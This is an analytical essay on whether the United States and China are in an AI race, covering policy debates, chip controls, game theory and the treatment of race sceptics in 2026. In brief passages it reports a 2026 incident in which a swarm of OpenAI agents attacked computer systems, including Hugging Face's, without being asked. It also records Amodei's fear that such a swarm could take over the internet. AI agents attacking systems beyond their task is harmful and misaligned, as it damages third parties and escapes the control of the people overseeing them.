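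President Trump kept the claim that the United States is in an AI race but changed what winning means. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the country is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it proposes fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling American chips to China can help win the race by that definition but could lose it if the goal is to reach AGI first, so people who agree that America must win may want opposite policies.

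Cabinet members were still using the language of a race in 2026. Brookings' podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with clips of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to keep its lead over a country that was "trailing substantially". In April the House Select Committee held a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". But official policy also came to include some cooperation on safety. Around the time Trump hosted Xi in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the hotline that November, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence favours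 putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

### Do both countries want the same thing?

Brandon Kirk Williams, then a senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, makes the academic case for the race in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). He calls the struggle over AI and innovation the defining geopolitical contest of the century. Much of the evidence comes from what Xi has told his own country. In June 2024, Xi urged Chinese scientists to fight on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition". The Communist Party then made new technologies, including AI, central to its economic plans. Local governments already supplied two-thirds of China's public science funding, and the city of Hefei alone runs twelve investment funds for high-tech industries.

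This is good evidence that Beijing is competing hard and has the United States in mind, but much weaker evidence that it is trying to reach AGI first. Williams expects AI to become a normal technology, as common as electricity, and the contest to last for decades.

Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution testified at the Select Committee's April hearing that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, and that AGI was not their goal. In the Brookings podcast, Chan described them as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously without organising policy around one breakthrough.

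China's published plans support Chan's view. The AI+ initiative, the most comprehensive statement of the country's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI. The plan puts more emphasis on robots and semiconductors, and for semiconductors it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now".

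Hawks who share Pottinger's view that the Party disguises its intentions will give little weight to published plans, but spending is harder to hide. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. A state project to build AGI would also require concentrating the country's computing power, and Transformer finds no sign that Beijing has tried to do this.

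But low spending may only reflect what Chinese companies can buy. Williams quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a blog post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was describing competition between companies, not countries, though Anthropic was the company he least wanted to control the most advanced AI.

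The premise is therefore doubtful for the Chinese government and closer to the truth for some Chinese laboratories. It could also become true of the government, which sees AI mainly as a tool for industry but might change its mind if an American company came close to AGI, or if American leaders kept saying that whoever built it first would rule the rest. R. David Edelman, a former Obama official who appeared with Chan, thinks that a race is already "more baked into the dynamic in China", and that American leaders use the idea more to justify policies they have already chosen.

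### Would the first to get there stay ahead?

The case for a decisive advantage depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. Suppose one country is three months ahead. At the ordinary pace, its rival will match its current AI in three months, and the lead may not matter much. But if the leader's AI can do research and speeds up its progress tenfold, it will make as much progress in three months as it would otherwise have made in two and a half years. A rival without such AI falls further behind every month, and the leader may be able to break into the rival's computers or build new weapons before the rival has a defence.

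Amodei made a version of this argument in early 2025, writing that if China could get millions of advanced chips, there would be a "bipolar world" in which it might put more talent and money into military uses of AI and take a commanding lead in everything. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reprints the passage. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had gone further in 2024, writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake."

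Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who has spent 35 years in the industry in both countries, disputes almost every step of this argument. He argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no finish line, because it improves continuously and competitors can copy what works. Even America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that a very intelligent AI would still need data and physical experiments to discover anything new, and these take time.

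Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. The Pentagon can take more than a year to certify one for classified work. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a model that was already 20 months old. A country that got far ahead would have to attack its rival to make full use of the lead, and he expects the retaliation would devastate both countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true if enough governments believed it.

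The size of the US lead depends on the measure. Graylin put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, while Chan told Congress it was several months or more. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the answer could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you asked.

Public tests cover only released models, and American companies hold back some of their strongest ones, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories may be wider than the tests suggest. The gap in chips is far wider. According to The Decoder, a 2026 policy paper by Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would provide about 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia that year. Even so, Graylin says a Chinese food delivery company trained a model close to the best American ones entirely on about 50,000 Huawei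 chips.

The record so far favours the sceptics, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite four years of chip controls. But for most of that time, people did most of the research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. If that continues, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than it was in 2024. The lead would not necessarily grow, because a Chinese company three months behind would soon have AI researchers of its own. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger, and this is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument about the race.

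### What would second place cost?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He gave two reasons, which Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. First, Chinese projects might build AI that nobody can control, a risk he said American companies were "carefully preventing". Second, if the Chinese projects kept control of their AI, Beijing could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-guided drones.

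The first reason is the weaker one. The journalist Alex Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are careless about losing control, and that American companies have not been all that careful. Shultz is hostile to Amodei, but the point is fair. The accident that helped persuade Amodei to write the essay happened at OpenAI, and an American lead does not protect anyone from accidents at American companies.

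On the second reason, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. He objects that a slightly better model does not produce drones, because someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. This objection can support hawks as well as doves. Amodei argued in 2025 that equally good AI on both sides might favour Beijing because China is very strong in manufacturing. If he is right, the United States needs better AI just to keep a military balance, though not necessarily a lead large enough to dominate China.

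Hawks also point to how the Chinese government already uses AI. Shultz accepts that Beijing is using it to tighten censorship and that local police have "predictive policing" tools. A world that depended on Chinese AI might have more of both. However, Beijing has done this while behind the United States in AI, so keeping China behind will not stop repression inside the country.

By most measures, China has been months behind the United States in AI for years, and the United States has not come to dominate it. Being second by a few months is evidently survivable, so losing the race would be "disastrous" only if the gap were much larger. Whether such a gap can open up is again the question of whether one country can gain a decisive advantage.

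Anthropic and Bauschard disagree about whether a large American lead would be safe. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would have a "commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". Bauschard replies that a commanding lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Both dangers are plausible, because each side in a close race is tempted to cut corners on safety, and a side that expects to lose badly is tempted to use force. Anyone who believes that second place would be disastrous has particular reason to worry about the use of force, because Chinese leaders may believe it too.

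### Would safety rules give up the lead?

Politicians rely on this premise most because it turns a claim about China into a reason not to regulate AI at home. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that such efforts were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Williams argues more carefully, warning against "undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks" without opposing all rules.

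Amodei himself had recently held a view close to Trump's. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he had changed his mind, and Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was how fast AI was starting to build better AI. The other was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

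Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. In November he added an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still thought a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable.

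Amodei wrote that the second step, the slowdown, must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in other countries, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He asked for better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one.

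Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is only three to six months, American companies can't take an extra year without exceeding his own limit. They would need either a much longer lead, which the chip controls are meant to provide, or an agreement with China. But the measures to extend the lead may make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and said that confrontation would disrupt global efforts to govern AI.

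Sceptics of the premise deny that safety measures are such a handicap. Graylin says that China regulates AI more heavily than either the United States or Europe. For several years, companies there have needed the internet regulator's approval before releasing a model, and the regulator has checked 700 or 800 of them. Chinese companies must also label AI-generated content and can be liable for harm, yet they have stayed close behind the leaders. This is good evidence against the claim that any regulation would lose the race, but it does little to answer the worry about speed limits, because checking a finished model, often for political content, sets a company back much less than delaying a more powerful one.

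AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if only the United States slowed down, China would slow too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy. The size of this effect depends on how much they copy. Chan considers distillation a serious problem but does not think it fully explains China's progress, since Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. If Chan is right, China would slow less than the United States, and the American lead would shrink, though not as fast as Trump's argument assumes.

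Whether two rivals can both slow down is a standard problem in game theory. Suppose each country scores 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. The best choice then depends on the score for racing while the other slows down. If winning the race brings lasting dominance, that score might be 5, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If any lead would be brief, or if hurried AI is dangerous to the country that builds it, the score might be 3, and each country does better by slowing down if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

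So the case against cooperation is strongest for people who already believe in a decisive advantage. Graylin thinks the commercial side of AI resembles a stag hunt and the security side resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes cooperation easier because each country can reward or punish the other's last move. But in both games a country needs a way to know what its rival is doing, which is why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators.

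In an open letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on such tools. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### Hawks can reject the premises

Several of these critics favour tough measures against China. Chan told the Select Committee that export controls were critical to national security and that no American technology should support China's military, but also said that the idea of a single AI race "oversimplifies the dynamic". Graylin would narrow the controls to military technology and weapons of mass destruction, but accepts that they could gain time in a war. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) wants Washington to threaten to "throttle"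 China to win a deal. The deal would have to slow both countries, he argues, because Beijing will never sign one that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", and he calls for chip controls, but he no longer believes that American companies must go as fast as they can.

Some hawks want stricter chip controls than Amodei does but care less about slowing AI development. Tarun Chhabra helped design the 2022 controls in the Biden White House and later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. Sacks, by contrast, would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Both men want the United States to beat China, but they disagree about how.

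Most of the premises concern technology or what Chinese officials want, and an expert's attitude toward the Communist Party does not determine whether any of them is true. An engineer who doubts that AI can improve itself rapidly, or a China specialist who has read the Five-Year Plan closely, may have information that hawks need more than anyone. If the country is not in the race its leaders describe, it could spend its money and political effort on the wrong things. But a listener who hears "this is not really a race" may take it to mean "China is not really a threat", and an expert who expects that reaction has a reason to keep the doubt quiet or add reassurances when expressing it.

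The critics' writing shows some signs of this caution. Near the start of his article, Graylin says that he does not mean to "suggest naïveté about Chinese strategic ambitions", a denial few people would make unless they expected the accusation. Chan put the policy advice under the heading "How America Can Win in AI" and endorsed export controls before proposing that most of the effort go elsewhere. Both choices fit the description of discourse mirroring given by the experts Cerny and Truex interviewed, though Graylin and Chan may simply have been saying what they think in the order that seemed clearest.

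## What happened to people who questioned the AI race

People who questioned the AI race in 2026 were generally attacked more harshly for contact with Chinese people than for their doubts about the race. The House Select Committee called Kyle Chan as a witness, while a senior congressman described Senator Bernie Sanders as a threat to national security for planning a panel with Chinese scientists. An investor in a Utah data centre accused local opponents of working for China, then admitted he had no evidence. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September, President Trump called the danger a hoax, but members of both parties pressed for new laws.

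### Bernie Sanders and the Chinese scientists

On April 29, 2026, Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a discussion at the Capitol on the danger of people losing control of AI. His guests included Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

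Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China were in an AI race, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He accepted that they were rivals, but wanted "safe zones" in which they could cooperate on AI safety. Tegmark objected to using China as an excuse for leaving harmful chatbots unregulated. Sanders did not deny that the countries were competing, but told reporters that competition "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on AI risk at the time.

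The attacks on Sanders began before the panel took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice, according to Domino Theory. Transformer quotes a reply from Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group. Fox News, Fox and Particle News carried further reactions. The table separates replies to Sanders's policy from replies about Sanders himself.

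| Who replied | What they said | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | The "real threat to AI safety" is letting another nation set the global standard | Policy |
| Bessent | Sanders had also turned to Chávez 20 years earlier | Sanders's judgement |
| Kelly | China was pushing Americans to stop building data centres, and Sanders was "walking right into it" | Sanders's judgement |
| Rep. Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee | Sanders is a threat to national security | Sanders himself |
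| Sen. Dave McCormick | The approach was "crazy", given Chinese theft and espionage | Policy |
| Rep. Pat Harrigan | Beijing locks down its own AI companies and should not get "a seat at the table" here | Policy and the guests |
| Michael Sobolik, Hudson Institute | Sanders's concerns were "overstated, but I respect them"; Americans should not partner with the Party on them | Policy |
| Steve Guest, conservative commentator | "Communist Bernie Sanders" was looking to the Party for leadership | Sanders himself |

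The critics had a fair point about the guests. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng has ties to the same committee. Anyone can check these ties, and the audience deserved to know about them because scientists in those positions may not be free to contradict their government. But Krueger and Tegmark, who hold no such positions, were also warning about AI, and the critics said little about whether the warning was right. Only Sobolik briefly addressed that question, calling the concerns overstated.

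Sanders also had critics on his own side. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a ban on new AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, criticized the bill itself, calling the ban "idiocy" and saying it would give China an edge.

None of this seems to have hurt Sanders much. In September he convened senators of both parties for a briefing on AI's dangers (Curi, *Scoop: Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing*, 2026). The same month, he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at a Washington event on limiting AI (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*, 2026).

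The administration also moved some way toward what Sanders had asked for. About a week after the panel, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and that Washington planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Bessent could reply that a government negotiating with a rival is different from a senator giving the rival's advisers a platform. But Trump had said a week earlier that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

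### The claim that China was behind opposition to data centres

Many Americans who opposed new data centres in 2026 were worried about farmland, water and electricity bills, as Superville and Tang (2026) noted in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. People can have these worries without any opinion on China, but some supporters of the projects suspected Beijing was involved. In March Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told an audience that if they were China and wanted to stop American data centres, they would use America's free press to influence people.

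Sam Lyman, formerly Bessent's adviser and chief speechwriter, tried to supply evidence in a report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-bitcoin think tank. He pointed out that Chinese state media warn Americans about the environmental and economic harm of data centres while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own. "The asymmetry is what gives the operation away," he wrote. He also accused left-wing groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American millionaire living in Shanghai, of repeating the Party's arguments. He could draw on a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham's network.

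Lyman offers reasonable evidence that Beijing wants Americans to build fewer data centres and publishes articles to that end, but much weaker evidence that those articles produced the opposition. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in China and the United States, thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting complaints that Americans already had. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, doubted that telling millions of people the Party had paid for their opinions would win them over. Conservative broadcasters also disagreed with one another, and some admitted that "a lot of the opposition is grassroots", according to Berger's *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers*.

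Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, went further than Lyman by accusing specific organisations. He was backing Stratos, a proposed 40,000-acre data centre campus in Box Elder County, Utah. On Fox Business on May 11, he suggested that the project's opponents had ties to the Chinese government, naming Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. CP24's *Kevin O’Leary accuses data centre opponents of being funded by China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Which adversary would want that? There's only one. It's China." In another interview, he said that his staff had examined IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices online, and had "found two cells inside of Utah", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

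The argument about adversaries rests on inferring who pays people from the opinions they hold, which is characteristic of a smear. O'Leary did not stand by the claim about IP addresses, which had at least sounded like evidence. On June 25 he wrote that he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the two organisations or the three people he had named, in a post reproduced by The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). He told FOX 13 News that he had received a legal demand letter before writing the post. On June 26 the presenter Maria Bartiromo read out an apology from the network, which Media Matters' *Fox Business anchor Maria Bartiromo apologizes for guest Kevin O'Leary accusing opponents* (2026) transcribed. Todd Weiler, a Utah state senator who had also spread the claim, wrote "Oops. I was duped. Sorry everyone," according to KSL NewsRadio.

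In early June Guthrie, a committee chairman, wrote to the director of the FBI and two of Trump's technology advisers to ask for a briefing on whether the government saw evidence of Chinese influence in the data centre debate, according to Michigan Public's version of the same story (2026). Asking for evidence is the right way to handle such a suspicion, but a local campaigner might still be uneasy that he had raised it with the FBI.

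O'Leary's accusation did not end the opposition to his Utah data center. In June he agreed to cut the land he would develop by 75 percent after public protest and demands from the president of Utah's senate, according to Entrepreneur's *Kevin O’Leary Said Demands to Shrink His Utah Data Center Were ‘Outrageous.’* In July he and Fox News were facing a defamation suit, as Fortune's *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by Chinese money* (2026) reported. Their lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the suit, calling the statements protected speech. O'Leary argued that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his statements as fact, according to Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims as fact*. However, state senator Weiler had evidently taken them as fact.

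O'Leary accused the people he named of serving a foreign government and took more than six weeks to correct the accusation. They had organisations behind them and could threaten to sue. An individual who writes to a county planning board has less protection and could reasonably decide that the next hearing is not worth the trouble.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The September debate was the largest test because the people questioning the race ran the companies that were supposed to win it. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness"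 (quoted in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, blaming the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On September 14 he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China." *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

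Trump also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that staying ahead of China would itself help with the risks. Neither argument shows how anyone would stop a swarm of AI agents that had escaped control, which was Amodei's main fear.

Trump's claim that Amodei was helping China was plainly wrong. China's foreign ministry criticised Amodei's essay on the same day that Trump made the claim. The state-run Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

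House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Although Amodei had not asked for a moratorium on AI development, Johnson ruled one out two days later, again citing the race with China, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He added that the companies could slow down if they wanted to.

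Johnson's position also has a gap, because if slowing down would lose the race, it should not matter whether Congress orders the slowdown or the companies choose it. Bessent took the same position in October. When an interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, did the same when he told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." In defense of this position, a single company's pause would barely set the country back because its American rivals would carry on. That is also why Amodei thought that one company acting alone would not make anyone safer.

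Sacks also questioned the executives' motives. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hamper newer competitors, and pointed out that they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. These are accusations of self-interest rather than disloyalty, and readers can weigh them against what the companies stood to gain.

Trump drew attention to the government's power over Amodei's company, writing that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and would continue to. In June the White House had used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The Pentagon had also tried to label the company a security risk. Both disputes began before the essay, so neither was a punishment for it. But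 an executive with government contracts could easily take Trump's post as a warning.

In Congress, calls for a slowdown helped people who wanted regulation. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. One bipartisan pair of House members promoted a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system, and another promoted a broader regulatory bill, the Frontier Act. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action. Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and Trump remained opposed.

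These legislators, who wanted to slow AI development, disagreed with the president and much of the industry but had little to fear from voters. A poll described in Domino Theory found that only about 30 percent of Democrats and roughly half of Republicans wanted America to accelerate AI innovation as quickly as possible, compared with 77 percent of technology company founders.

### Experts who kept their platforms

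Several experts disputed the idea of an AI race at established institutions without any visible penalty. The Council on Foreign Relations hosted Alvin Wang Graylin on a podcast episode whose title called the race a myth. Brookings put the question "Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?" to Chan and R. David Edelman. Chan also told the Select Committee that the idea of a single race was an oversimplification, at a hearing whose title presupposed Chinese theft of American AI.

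In the same month on Capitol Hill, Chan in his testimony and Xue at the Sanders panel both said that the idea of an AI race was misleading. The panel drew criticism from a cabinet secretary and several members of Congress, mostly before Xue spoke. No comparable reaction to Chan is on record, which suggests that the critics objected to something other than the claim about the race.

The two cases are hard to compare. Sanders is much more famous than Chan, Republicans attack him on most subjects, and he had just proposed to stop data centre construction. Chan also endorsed export controls, which Sanders's guests from Beijing were unlikely to do. Still, the attacks on the panel focused on who was invited, which fits the older pattern in which contacts in China count against an expert more than doubts about a policy do.

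Brookings has also kept its ties with legislators of both parties. In May 2026 Ryan Hass, one of the best-known critics of the hard line, interviewed Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican. Hass introduced the event as the start of a multi-year effort on how the United States could "best sharpen its edge for dealing competitively with China", according to the transcript of Brookings' *US-China Competition* (2026).

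### Mirroring or belief

Hass's introduction could be discourse mirroring, meant to win a hearing for milder views, or it could equally be a plain description of the project by someone who thinks the United States should compete well. The same doubt applies to many critics of the race. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios that Washington must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" and that "obviously the CCP is our adversary." His group has been courting conservatives, so he had a reason to say this whether or not he believed it, as many conservatives do.

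A text cannot show whether a critic of the race believes that China is a grave threat or says so only to get a hearing, because the words can be the same in both cases. Suppose that 40 of 100 critics believe it, and that 36 of them open by saying so. If 36 of the other 60 open the same way to get a hearing, a reader who takes such an opening as sincere will be right half the time. If only four of the 60 do, the reader will be right nine times in ten. Nobody has counted how many critics say it without believing it.

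One can also compare what people tell different audiences, or what they say now with what they said before they had anything to gain. Amodei does fairly well on this test. He was calling for chip controls in early 2025, and a year later he still thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, so he did not invent his worries about China to sell a slowdown. The public record doesn't allow the same test for Chan, Graylin and Steinhauser, and it would be unfair to assume that they are pretending.

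Opening with a warning about China, sincere or not, offers limited protection. Amodei warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead, but Trump still suggested that the calls for a slowdown pleased Beijing. Such warnings also create a problem abroad. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pointed out that Beijing will wonder what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington restricts China's access to computing power at the same time.

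### The people who said nothing

The record covers only critics who spoke out, and they were unusually hard to intimidate. Sanders is a senator who doesn't need a job from the people attacking him. Amodei and Altman run two of the most important companies in the world. Graylin has worked in the industry for 35 years. A 26-year-old congressional aide, or a think tank fellow hoping for a post at the Commerce Department, has much more to lose by calling the race a mistake. If such people keep quiet, there is no article, angry reply or penalty to record.

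Suppose 100 AI policy staff doubt the race claim. Ten have secure positions and criticize it without penalty, while 90 stay silent to protect their careers. An outsider would see ten critics and no punishments, which is also what they would see if only ten people doubted the claim and nobody was afraid. The lack of visible penalties is therefore weak evidence that people feel free to speak, and silence is equally weak evidence that they don't. If the attacks on Sanders and the polite treatment of Chan both count as proof of intimidation, then no event could contradict the theory that critics are intimidated.

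Confidential surveys and interviews are the obvious way to tell the two situations apart, but the best ones on Washington's China experts, by Cerny and Truex, asked about pressure over China policy as a whole, not whether AI policy staff felt pressed to endorse the race. It is therefore an inference that general pressure over China led people to stay silent about AI.

It is reasonable in some respects to infer that the pressure against dissent on China extends to AI. The two fields share think tanks, funders and congressional committees, and an aide who has learned to be careful about Taiwan will probably be careful about chips. Samm Sacks told Transformer that it was an "open secret in DC" that one could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. That shows a reward for using the race claim, though, not a punishment for doubting it. The pressure may also be weaker over AI. Many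 people who work on AI policy come from engineering or the technology industry and have careers to go back to. More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed the open letter on tools for slowing down, and by the autumn of 2026 worrying aloud about AI was respectable in both parties. If fear does keep AI staff quiet, it probably discourages them most from supporting work with Chinese scientists and officials, and least from supporting regulation of American companies.

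Some of the most direct testimony that the race claim makes dissent harder comes from China. Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference in summer 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for dominance. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said that line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, relayed by Sacks, but it describes the same problem American doves complain of. Like them, an official in Beijing who proposes slowing down has to explain why the other side would not simply win.

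## Other explanations for the race claim's hold on policy

Officials may repeat the claim that America must win an AI race with China for reasons other than fear of looking soft. Technology companies have promoted the claim for years, and some have profited from it. People who accept it may hold the posts that decide policy, so doubters could speak freely and still be overruled. Officials may also repeat the claim because they believe it. Any of these explanations could account for the same public statements, so a fair test requires comparing what else each one predicts.

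| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of social costs | Officials doubt the claim more in private than in public, and people with secure positions criticise it more boldly | Officials sound just as hawkish in private |
| Industry lobbying | Companies fit the claim to their business, and policy follows the companies | Politicians use the claim against the companies |
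| Policy capture | Policy changes when the people in office change, whatever outsiders argue | New appointees keep the old policy, or outsiders overturn it |
| Sincere belief | Private and public views match, and believers accept costs to win the race | People who invoke the race help China catch up when it pays |

### What companies have gained from the race

The main study of lobbying is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 working paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which Liu drew on for the article in Transformer. An early example of lobbying that used the race claim is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, told senators that if they restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition,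 "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

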